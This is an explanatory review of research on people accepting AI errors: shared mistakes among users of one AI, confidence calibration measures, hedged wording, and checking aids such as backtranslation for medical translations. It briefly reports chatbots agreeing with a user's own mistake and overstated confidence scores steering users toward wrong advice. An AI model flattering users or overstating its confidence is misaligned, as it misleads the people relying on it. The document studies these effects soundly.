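People often test a doubtful claim by asking whether others agree. This works if the others make different mistakes. If five translators each misread a phrase 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three misread it is less than 1%. But if all five paste the phrase into the same program and accept the result, they are all wrong whenever the program is wrong, so their agreement doesn't make the translation any more likely to be right.

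Most users do not copy everything the AI says, so their errors are only partly shared. Suppose an AI chooses between two possible answers and is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that users are right 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, roughly as the inexperienced radiologists were in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Each user is then right 62% of the time overall. The table compares a majority vote among such users with a vote among equally accurate people whose mistakes are independent.

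| Number of people voting | Majority right, all using the same AI | Majority right, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 68% | 72% |
| 101 | 70% | 99% |

The users of the shared AI can't do much better than 70%, however many of them vote. Adding voters cancels out some individual carelessness but doesn't help when the AI misleads most of them. Real people also find the same cases hard, so even without an AI a large group would fall short of 99%.

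The same pattern appeared on a small scale in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Participants who used the AI made nearly all their mistakes on one type of sample, and they continued to do so after the AI was turned off. A colleague who had used the same AI would therefore have been a poor choice for a second opinion, even after they stopped using it.

Asking the same chatbot twice is a weak check. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but if they match, they may be right or the chatbot may be making the same mistake each time. The check is even weaker when the chatbot tends to agree with its user, because a learner who writes "I think it should be 'pays'" may get their own mistake back as what looks like a second opinion.

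When an AI makes the same error for many users, the error is easier to repair once somebody finds it, because a developer can correct it for everyone at once. However many users receive the error, finding it takes someone who can read the output, though one such reader may be enough.

### What stops an error

The Virginia phrase became known because students who could read it reported it. In the museum experiment, too, only the small group with good Spanish noticed every type of error. A bilingual reader can stop an error from spreading at any stage, but only if they see the text before somebody acts on it.

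A teacher can also check AI feedback for a learner. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed every message from the AI model LearnLM before students saw it. The tutors passed 74.4% of the 3,617 messages without edits and found only five factual errors, though they may have overlooked others. Immediately afterwards, these students did about as well as those who worked with a human tutor. The check required a lot of reading, with more than 700 messages reviewed for each factual error found.

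Checks that learners must start themselves seem to work less well. In the programming study, model answers appeared after every practice question, but survey participants whose wrong answers had been accepted spent a median of only seven seconds on the feedback. One interviewee admitted that they did not usually read the model answers after being marked correct. Participants who realised that the software had accepted a mistake had about three times the odds of answering the later question correctly. The statistics learners had a textbook, a search engine and a bonus for finding errors, but still reported few.

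Even a learner who reads the model answers may not know enough to benefit from them. Another interviewee, who answered every programming question wrongly, could not tell whether the software was right and so agreed with it by default. This student read the model answers but could see only that they differed from their own, and wanted a tutor to explain them.

A visible consequence can alert people to an error in text they cannot judge. Xiao and colleagues conclude that museum visitors who felt the effect of a bad translation became more willing to reconsider using the software, though the difference in their ratings was small. Such consequences come after the first person has made the mistake, so at best they protect later users.

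*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning at the start would keep people from inheriting an AI's mistakes. Its three experiments used the same tissue task. The figures are the shares of samples people misjudged, counting only the type the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Information at the start | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
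| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can roughly halve these errors, although in the first the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. But in the third, while the AI was on, people who had read the warning made almost as many mistakes as those who had not, and about eight times as many as people who worked alone.

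Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still reduced what people retained from the AI, because the warned group did not differ significantly afterwards from the group that had worked alone. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the experiment does not settle whether the warning had this effect. In the first two experiments, the warnings also made no detectable difference to how people classified the new, ambiguous samples.

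## Whether showing the AI's uncertainty reduces wrong acceptance

Vicente and Matute tested warnings that an AI made mistakes, but the warnings didn't identify which answers were wrong. Software can often estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and a developer can show that estimate as a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An English speaker who knows no Spanish could then send the translations marked as safe and hold back the doubtful ones. This works only if the estimates are good and people act on them sensibly.

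### What calibration means

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level of stated confidence, the share of right answers equals that level. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the condition as

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Of the answers marked 80%, 80% are right.

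Real scores seldom meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − accuracy|

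Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a grammar checker makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right:

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 4 points | 2.4 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| **All** | **100** | **90** | **90%** | | **ECE = 3.4 points** |

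This checker is slightly overconfident. The ECE alone would not show this because it ignores the direction of each gap, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

A confidence score can also be calibrated for a whole set of answers but badly wrong for part of it. Suppose a hospital's software translates 90 leaflets into Spanish, 95% of them correctly, and 10 into Somali, 45% of them correctly. Overall, 90% of the translations are correct. If the software gives every leaflet a confidence score of 90%, its ECE is zero, even though fewer than half of the Somali leaflets are safe to hand out.

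The same example shows why calibration is not enough. If every answer gets a confidence score of 90%, the scores are no more useful than a published accuracy figure, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

### What a good score is worth

In the earlier worked example, user A could not tell the 90 right suggestions from the 10 wrong ones. Suppose a right suggestion does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 20 units of harm. Accepting all 100 then does a net 110 units of harm, and about 95% of the suggestions would have to be right for user A to break even.

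Now suppose the checker marks 80 suggestions as 97.5% likely to be right and the other 20 as 60% likely, and that both figures are accurate. The first group contains 78 right suggestions and 2 wrong ones, and the second contains 12 right and 8 wrong. User A accepts only the first group, because only 97.5% is above the break-even point. The net value is 78 − (2 × 20) = +38.

User A knows no more grammar than before, but now accepts 87% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. That is slightly better than the 1.8 of user B, who had some skill. B's original choices were worth only +21.

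Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The next table compares four ways of marking the same 100 suggestions, for a user who accepts anything marked above 95%.

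| Marks | Right suggestions in each group | ECE | AUC | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 90% | 90 | 0 points | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80 at 97.5%, 20 at 60% | 78 and 12 | 0 points | 0.83 | +38 |
| 80 at 90%, 20 at 50% | 78 and 12 | 8 points | 0.83 | 0 |
| 80 at 97.5%, 20 at 60%, assigned at random | 72 and 18 | 12 points | 0.50 | −88 |

The marks in the third row distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones as well as the marks in the second row do, but they are too low, so the user rejects everything. A developer could fix this by raising the numbers. No similar adjustment would fix the fourth row, where the marks carry no information about which suggestions are correct and the user does exactly as badly as user A, who accepted four suggestions in five at random.

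A good score is also less useful when mistakes do little harm. If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point is 50%, and the user should accept even the suggestions marked 60%. The marks then have no effect on what the user should accept, because they matter only when some are above the break-even point and others are below it.

### How good the scores of current language models are

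Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Marking all 100 suggestions 90% gives a Brier score of 0.090, and the informative marks of 97.5% and 60% give 0.068, although the ECE is zero in both cases. Unlike the confidence-weighted accuracy that Ki and colleagues used, the Brier score does not reward overstating confidence.

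*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading language models on 200 private questions and used the Brier score to grade the confidence they gave for their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and gives its true chance of being right. This can happen because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that is right 80% of the time but always gives 100% confidence scores 0.20, which is slightly worse than the score of about 0.19 for guessing among four options with 25% confidence.

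Two of the models did better than the human tester, though one person is a weak baseline. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved the scores. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a user cannot assume that an upgrade has made the percentages more trustworthy.

A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear method can read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from this activity, and that the model's stated confidence lies along a different and almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error in every model tested. A developer could make this adjustment, but a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is could not.

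Training can help too. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model for calibration turned most of its errors into low-confidence errors without making its reasoning less accurate. Under a strict definition, the rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold. The model also expressed less confidence in its correct answers, so some users would probably reject more good advice.

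These results come from questions with known answers. A developer would have to test separately whether the scores hold up for a learner's essay or a Somali leaflet, with expert readers marking the results.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Chatbots normally explain an answer without giving a percentage for their confidence, so readers have to judge from the prose how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information readers lose this way. They took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, then asked 122 people to read the models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

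| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence is normally distributed, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The overestimate is partly understandable if readers expected a chatbot's usual accuracy.

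In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening expressed more certainty. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding a paragraph of reasons to a doubtful answer may therefore cancel part of the effect of saying that it is doubtful.

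Steyvers and colleagues assigned the three wordings regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects that confidence, they analysed only the judgements where the two matched. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No reader used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so the result does not show whether people would learn to rely on it.

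The honest wording improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own choices more accurate when they picked an answer after rating each option. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

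The score helped User A only because User A could reject a suggestion and keep the sentence as it was. Someone who must give an answer cannot do this, and neither could the museum visitors who had to choose a photograph. The sender of a Spanish notice does have an alternative, and can telephone an interpreter if the score is low.

### Testing "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedged wording in AI answers changes people's behavior. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw a fictional search engine's answers, which were based on those Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. All participants could also search the internet.

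One group saw plain answers. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
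| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised users' accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those without the AI, though the AI answered yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, as random guessing would.

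Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. This isolates the effect of the wording. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within the same groups, and its last column gives the d′ that these rates imply.

| Group and wording | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
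| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

The hedges made people less willing to accept any answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges placed at random could hardly do more than change how readily people accept answers overall, unless they prompted people to check the answers.

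Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They also seem to have been more careful with unhedged answers, agreeing with 56% of the wrong ones, compared with about 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Checking answers this way would explain why the first-person group was more accurate overall.

That benefit depends on users being able to check the answer elsewhere. The no-AI group reached the right answer about three times in four, mostly by searching the internet, so ordinary people could find the answers. If the same phrase appeared above a Spanish translation, a reader who knows no Spanish might have no way to check the translation.

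People also understood the hedges in different ways. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 people thought it had been unable to answer properly. A few thought that it wanted to appear more human, or that its makers wanted to avoid liability. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal disclaimer has little reason to act on it, and might be right to ignore it if the same words appear on every answer.

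### When the score is wrong

Hedges placed at random give users no information about whether an answer is right, but a bad confidence score can steer them toward wrong answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot had solved about a quarter.

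The researchers called the AI calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was calibrated and by only 2 where it was miscalibrated.

Fregosi and colleagues in effect compared puzzles where the label correctly indicated whether the suggestion was right with puzzles where it misled. This differs from calibration in the sense defined above. If a well-calibrated system marks ten answers 60%, about four will be wrong, and those errors are not failures of calibration. Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle, in a fixed order. Because there were eight of one kind and seven of the other, the labels gave almost no information about which suggestions were right, and no participant had a reliable score to learn from.

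People still gave up right answers much more often when wrong advice came with high confidence than with medium or low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of automation bias that compares how often people gave up a right first answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence, 0.14 with low confidence and 0.07 with medium confidence. A value of 1 would mean that people gave up and kept right answers equally often, so they usually kept them even when the wrong advice was confident.

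Showing low confidence did harm when the AI was right, because people who had solved a puzzle wrongly usually rejected the correct solution if it was labelled "low". A similar index compares how often people with a wrong first answer refused right advice with how often they took it. It was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful (2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87), which gives a developer who wants satisfied users a reason to display more confidence than the system's accuracy justifies.

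Overstating an AI's confidence may sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people became more accurate when an AI's confidence was overstated. That is plausible when people take too little advice, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. But the exaggeration would also push people towards the AI's wrong answers, and people who did not know about it could not correct for it.

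People rarely notice on their own when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In an online experiment, participants guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Most people given the underconfident or overconfident version did not realise that the confidence figures were off. The overconfident version led people to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident version led them to reject more correct advice.

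The researchers then repeated the experiment, but told people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Most people could now recognise the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected right advice more often, and their final accuracy did not improve. The AI raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points for people told it was overconfident and by 7.0 for those told it was underconfident, compared with 12.5 for those with the calibrated version.

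Participants who were warned that the AI's confidence percentages were unreliable lost trust in its answers as well as in the percentages, although the answers were equally accurate in every group. They lost trust even in the underconfident AI, whose answers were better than its percentages suggested. Someone who knows that an AI overstates its confidence by 10 points could, in principle, subtract 10 from each figure, but participants didn't respond this way. A label warning that a score is unreliable may therefore be a poor substitute for correcting the score.

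A displayed confidence score can also change how sure users are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found in a randomised experiment that users' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. A system that passes a case to a human expert whenever the user feels unsure would therefore work badly with an overconfident AI, because the AI would make users feel more sure too.

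### Percentages and price ranges

The probabilities that a real system produces can help people who know little about a subject, even if the probabilities are imperfect. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. An image-recognition system ranked the possible labels, and about half of the participants also saw the probability it gave each label, with a coloured bar.

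| Photographs | Before AI advice | With ranked labels | With ranked labels and probabilities | The AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| All | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

The "before" column covers both groups. Showing the probabilities raised accuracy by five points overall, but people would have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's first choice. With plants, which most participants said they could not identify well, the probabilities seem to have helped mainly by bringing people closer to doing that. They benefited by accepting correct advice they had been refusing, but the published averages do not show whether they accepted fewer wrong labels. With animals, which they knew better, participants were about as accurate as the AI.

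People were right more often with the display, but they were not significantly more confident. Their accuracy might have improved more with a better signal, because the system gave the correct label a probability above 50% for only 15 of the 32 photographs.

A developer could also explain why the AI is unsure. Sometimes the case itself is unpredictable, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, and sometimes the system has seen too few similar cases, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The difference could matter to someone sending a translation. The sender can rewrite ambiguous English, but if the software has learned from too little Somali, rewriting may not be enough and the sender may need an interpreter.

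In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty caused by variability in the data and uncertainty caused by gaps in the AI's knowledge. In two experiments with 80 people each, participants estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range and could then revise their estimates. In the first experiment, some learned that the range reflected variability in the data and others that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. In the second, some saw the two sources of uncertainty rated separately, from "very low" to "very high".

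People relied less on the AI as its uncertainty rose, but the source of the uncertainty made no significant difference in either experiment. On average, people moved 88% of the way from their first estimate to the middle of the AI's range when uncertainty from both sources was rated very low, and 18% of the way when both were rated very high. The typical participant in the very high condition did not move at all. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the two sources of uncertainty separately rejected highly uncertain advice more often.

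The participants had passed tests on what the two kinds of uncertainty meant, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result. But whichever kind they were shown, they could only move towards the advice or keep their original answer. The explanation might be more useful to a sender who can rewrite an ambiguous sentence, but this experiment could not show that.

Responding less to wide ranges was sensible in the first experiment, because the researchers had centred wider ranges further from the true price. Ignoring the advice completely is harder to defend, because even a poor estimate from an AI may be better than a guess by someone who knows nothing about local house prices.

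### The cost in right advice refused

Any display that makes people more cautious will lead them to refuse some correct advice, and how much they refuse depends on where the warnings appear. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and with right answers by 3.0. Half of the answers were wrong, so the hedges prevented more mistakes than they caused.

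If a tool is right 90% of the time, hedging 100 of its answers at random would prevent about 0.8 wrong acceptances and lead people to refuse about 2.7 right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as refusing a right one. The impersonal hedges would prevent about 1.5 wrong acceptances and lead people to refuse 10.5 right answers, or about seven for each wrong acceptance prevented.

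If the developer put the first-person hedge only on the 20 suggestions that the checker marked 60%, of which 8 are wrong, it would prevent about 0.7 wrong acceptances and about 0.4 right ones. Limiting the hedge this way would keep nearly all of the benefit while losing only about a seventh as many right acceptances. The improvement comes entirely from using the checker's score to decide where to put the hedge.

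Even there, the phrase would leave most of the harm in place, because it changes the response to about one wrong answer in twelve. User A avoided all eight of those wrong suggestions by rejecting everything marked 60%, but also rejected 12 right ones. For high-stakes messages, a developer might do better to tell the user what to do, for example not to send the message until someone who reads Spanish has seen it.

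Frequent hedging may also drive people away from a useful tool. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the search engine again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers. Hedging does no harm if it puts people off an AI that is right half the time, but it might do a great deal of harm if honesty about the 5% of answers an AI gets wrong leads people to abandon one that is right 95% of the time.

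### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests whether two cues make physicians less likely to accept a chatbot's incorrect recommendations uncritically. The intervention tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and adds a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial's registration gives a start date in January 2026 and a planned enrolment of 50, and names ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models concerned. It includes no results.

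Because the remedy combines the accuracy figure and the colours, comparing physicians who receive both with physicians who receive neither cannot show which of them works. In theory, an accuracy figure can change how willing physicians are to follow the model in general, while a signal that changes from case to case can help them distinguish its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

A trial with four groups could separate the effects by giving one group the figure, one the colours, one both and one neither. It would need more than 50 physicians, since 50 would leave only 12 or 13 in each group. It should also report how often physicians followed right recommendations and how often they followed wrong ones, because a higher average score would not show how much good advice they had refused.

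A traffic light's colours are only as reliable as the information used to set them. A developer could, for example, turn the light green only when three other language models all support ChatGPT's diagnosis. Their agreement is a good check only if the models make different mistakes, and the same is true of agreement among people who consult the same AI.

But language models are trained on much of the same text, and a case description that leaves out a vital finding could lead all of them to a wrong diagnosis. If ChatGPT were wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the other models all made the same mistake in four of them, four wrong diagnoses would get a green light. In the 100-suggestion example, four errors in the trusted group instead of two would reduce the net value from +38 to −2. A physician might also check these four cases less carefully than without a light, because several models appear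 to agree.

This weakness may not show up in a trial where researchers write the errors themselves. If they insert a false diagnosis into ChatGPT's advice, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial of flawed chatbot advice, the other models will probably disagree with it and the light will turn red. Other models are more likely to make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. A trial that used unaltered advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with the dermatologists, would be a harder and more realistic test of the light.

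## Whether checking aids and changes to the procedure reduce wrong acceptance

Users who cannot verify an AI's output must also take its confidence score on trust. A developer can give them something they can judge in their own terms, such as a translation back into English for a sender who reads no Spanish. Checking aids like this are meant to supply an ability that users lack. A developer can also keep the advice the same and change the procedure for when or how it appears, for example by asking people for their own answer first. This approach assumes that users have the ability to judge the advice but are not using it.

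### Four aids for senders who cannot read Spanish

Ki and colleagues compared four checking aids in an experiment on sharing COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They recruited 73 English speakers and analysed the answers of 72, 18 for each aid. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations, half of them unsafe to share. For each translation, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", then saw the aid and chose again.

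- Error highlights: a quality estimation model called xCOMET coloured the Spanish words it classed as wrong, with different colours for minor, major and critical errors.
- Written explanation: the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation in a sentence or two of English.
- Backtranslation: Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- Question-and-answer table: Llama 3 wrote two or three questions about the English original, then answered them once from the original and once from a backtranslation. The table showed the answers side by side, in orange if they matched and in blue if they differed.

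If the English text had "mild" symptoms and the Spanish had "severe" ones, someone with the table would see the two words side by side in blue and would not have to search for the difference.

| Aid | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Safe translations approved | Unsafe translations approved | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 31.3% | 1.5 |
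| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 37.8% | 1.2 |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% | 1.0 |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 45.4% | 0.8 |

Before seeing any aid, people approved 73.3% of the safe translations and 49.1% of the unsafe ones, a d′ of about 0.6. So they were not just guessing, perhaps because many Spanish words resemble English ones. Every aid except the highlights raised accuracy significantly. The group with the table finished highest, but it also started highest and gained slightly less than the backtranslation group (10.6 points against 11.3). The final scores of those two groups did not differ significantly.

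Written explanations led to the most switches from right to wrong, but most of these did little harm. In 31 of the 48 switches, people had correctly approved a safe translation and then decided it needed review, which would take up some of a bilingual reader's time. Switches towards sharing an unsafe translation were about equally rare with every aid, at 12 to 17 of roughly 360 decisions.

More often, people approved an unsafe translation at the start and the aid did not change their minds. People corrected 39 of 83 mistaken initial approvals with the table and 37 of 89 with backtranslation. The written explanation did best, with 45 of 85 corrected, but it also made people less willing to approve good translations, so part of its effect was to make them more cautious overall. With the other three aids, people remained significantly worse at spotting bad translations than at confirming good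 ones.

Participants rated the explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslation and the table, although accuracy rose only about half as much with the explanations. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Someone who doesn't know Spanish is no more able to check the explanation than the translation.

The highlights got the lowest rating for helpfulness (3.83) and the highest for mental effort. They marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, whereas those in Han and colleagues' game marked English words. Highlights of this kind suit people who can judge and repair the marked text, though even for them the benefit is uncertain. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights with 42 professional translators, who could read both languages. The benefit depended on the language, the type of text and the translator's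 speed. Highlights based on other professionals' corrections differed only modestly in their effect from automatic ones.

### How backtranslation can hide an error or invent one

Backtranslation uses software to translate a text into another language and then back, and the sender sees only the original and the final version. Suppose a pharmacist writes "Take once a day" and the software leaves "once" unchanged, producing "Tome once al día", which means "Take eleven a day" in Spanish. If the software also leaves "once" unchanged when translating back into English, the pharmacist sees "Take once a day" and concludes that the Spanish is right.

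Translating the text back can also introduce an error when the original translation was correct. A sender who had written about small screens might get back the phrase "girls in glasses" from the museum experiment, and would then reject the correct Spanish.

Whether backtranslation is worth using depends mainly on how many errors it hides. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 outputs are wrong and each error does 20 units of harm. If translating back makes 5 of the right translations look wrong and hides 3 of the errors, a sender who trusts it will send 85 right translations and 3 wrong ones, for a net value of +25 instead of the −110 from sending everything. If it hides 5 errors, the net value falls to −15.

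The experiment by Ki and colleagues may make backtranslation look better than it is in practice. They created errors by altering some human translations, so Google Translate was not translating its own mistakes back. Backtranslation will probably reveal an error that someone has written into good Spanish, but it may miss a word that the same program confuses in both directions. The question-and-answer table has the same weakness because it uses a backtranslation, and it can reveal an error only if one of its two or three questions covers it.

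### Physicians with Chinese discharge instructions

An earlier study, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), used the software's own errors. The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions. They asked the physicians whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The researchers had chosen sentences that were likely to cause trouble, and bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

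The physicians first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw backtranslations, also by Google Translate, and 30 saw a quality estimate in words: the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it and missed significant parts.

The quality estimates, but not the backtranslations, significantly raised the physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy, though that score can rise just because physicians become more confident. Backtranslation did much better than the quality estimates on the dangerous sentences. This table gives some of Mehandru and colleagues' published examples.

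| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with backtranslation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The quality estimator labelled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning. A physician could reasonably take that as good enough, since the label did not show whether the missing part was a polite phrase or a dose. The estimator also rated two of the nine translations with moderate or greater risk as fully consistent with the original. With a backtranslation, physicians could read an English sentence and use their medical knowledge to judge whether the problem mattered.

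Some of the advantage may have come from general caution, since the physicians with backtranslations scored higher on bad translations, but those with quality estimates scored higher on good ones. In an emergency department, rejecting a good translation may mean the patient goes home without written instructions in Chinese.

The group with quality estimates was also more confident than the backtranslation group about using its system in clinical work (2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6). Garbled backtranslations make translation software look bad, so a hospital that chose an aid by asking its staff might reject the one that exposed more of the dangerous errors.

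### More confidence without better translations

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms, such as a message to a hotel, while software translated them into Czech or Estonian. The researchers randomly switched backtranslation, highlights and suggested paraphrases on and off. Participants could rewrite their English in response to what they saw, and native speakers rated the results.

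With backtranslation, people's confidence in their translations rose by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, while quality rose slightly but not significantly. The extra confidence was not always a mistake, because most of the translations were good, averaging 4.19 out of 5. But confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14), and people were as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that translated better.

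Rewriting sometimes helped. One person's "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as teaching a son who was an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another person replaced "has expired" with "out of date", which made the Czech worse. The study by Zouhar and colleagues suggests that seeing a problem is easier than fixing it when people don't know the language. This does not conflict with the finding that backtranslation helps people reject bad translations, because the researchers never asked people whether to send or withhold a message.

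### Making people think before they accept

Other researchers have tried to make people think harder about the advice, mostly without changing its content. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance and push people to reason about the case. One version showed an explanation only when the person asked for it. In a task about food choices, these interruptions reduced over-reliance more than displaying explanations did. But people tended to trust and like the more demanding designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

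The results are weaker for language models, which produce longer and more persuasive advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

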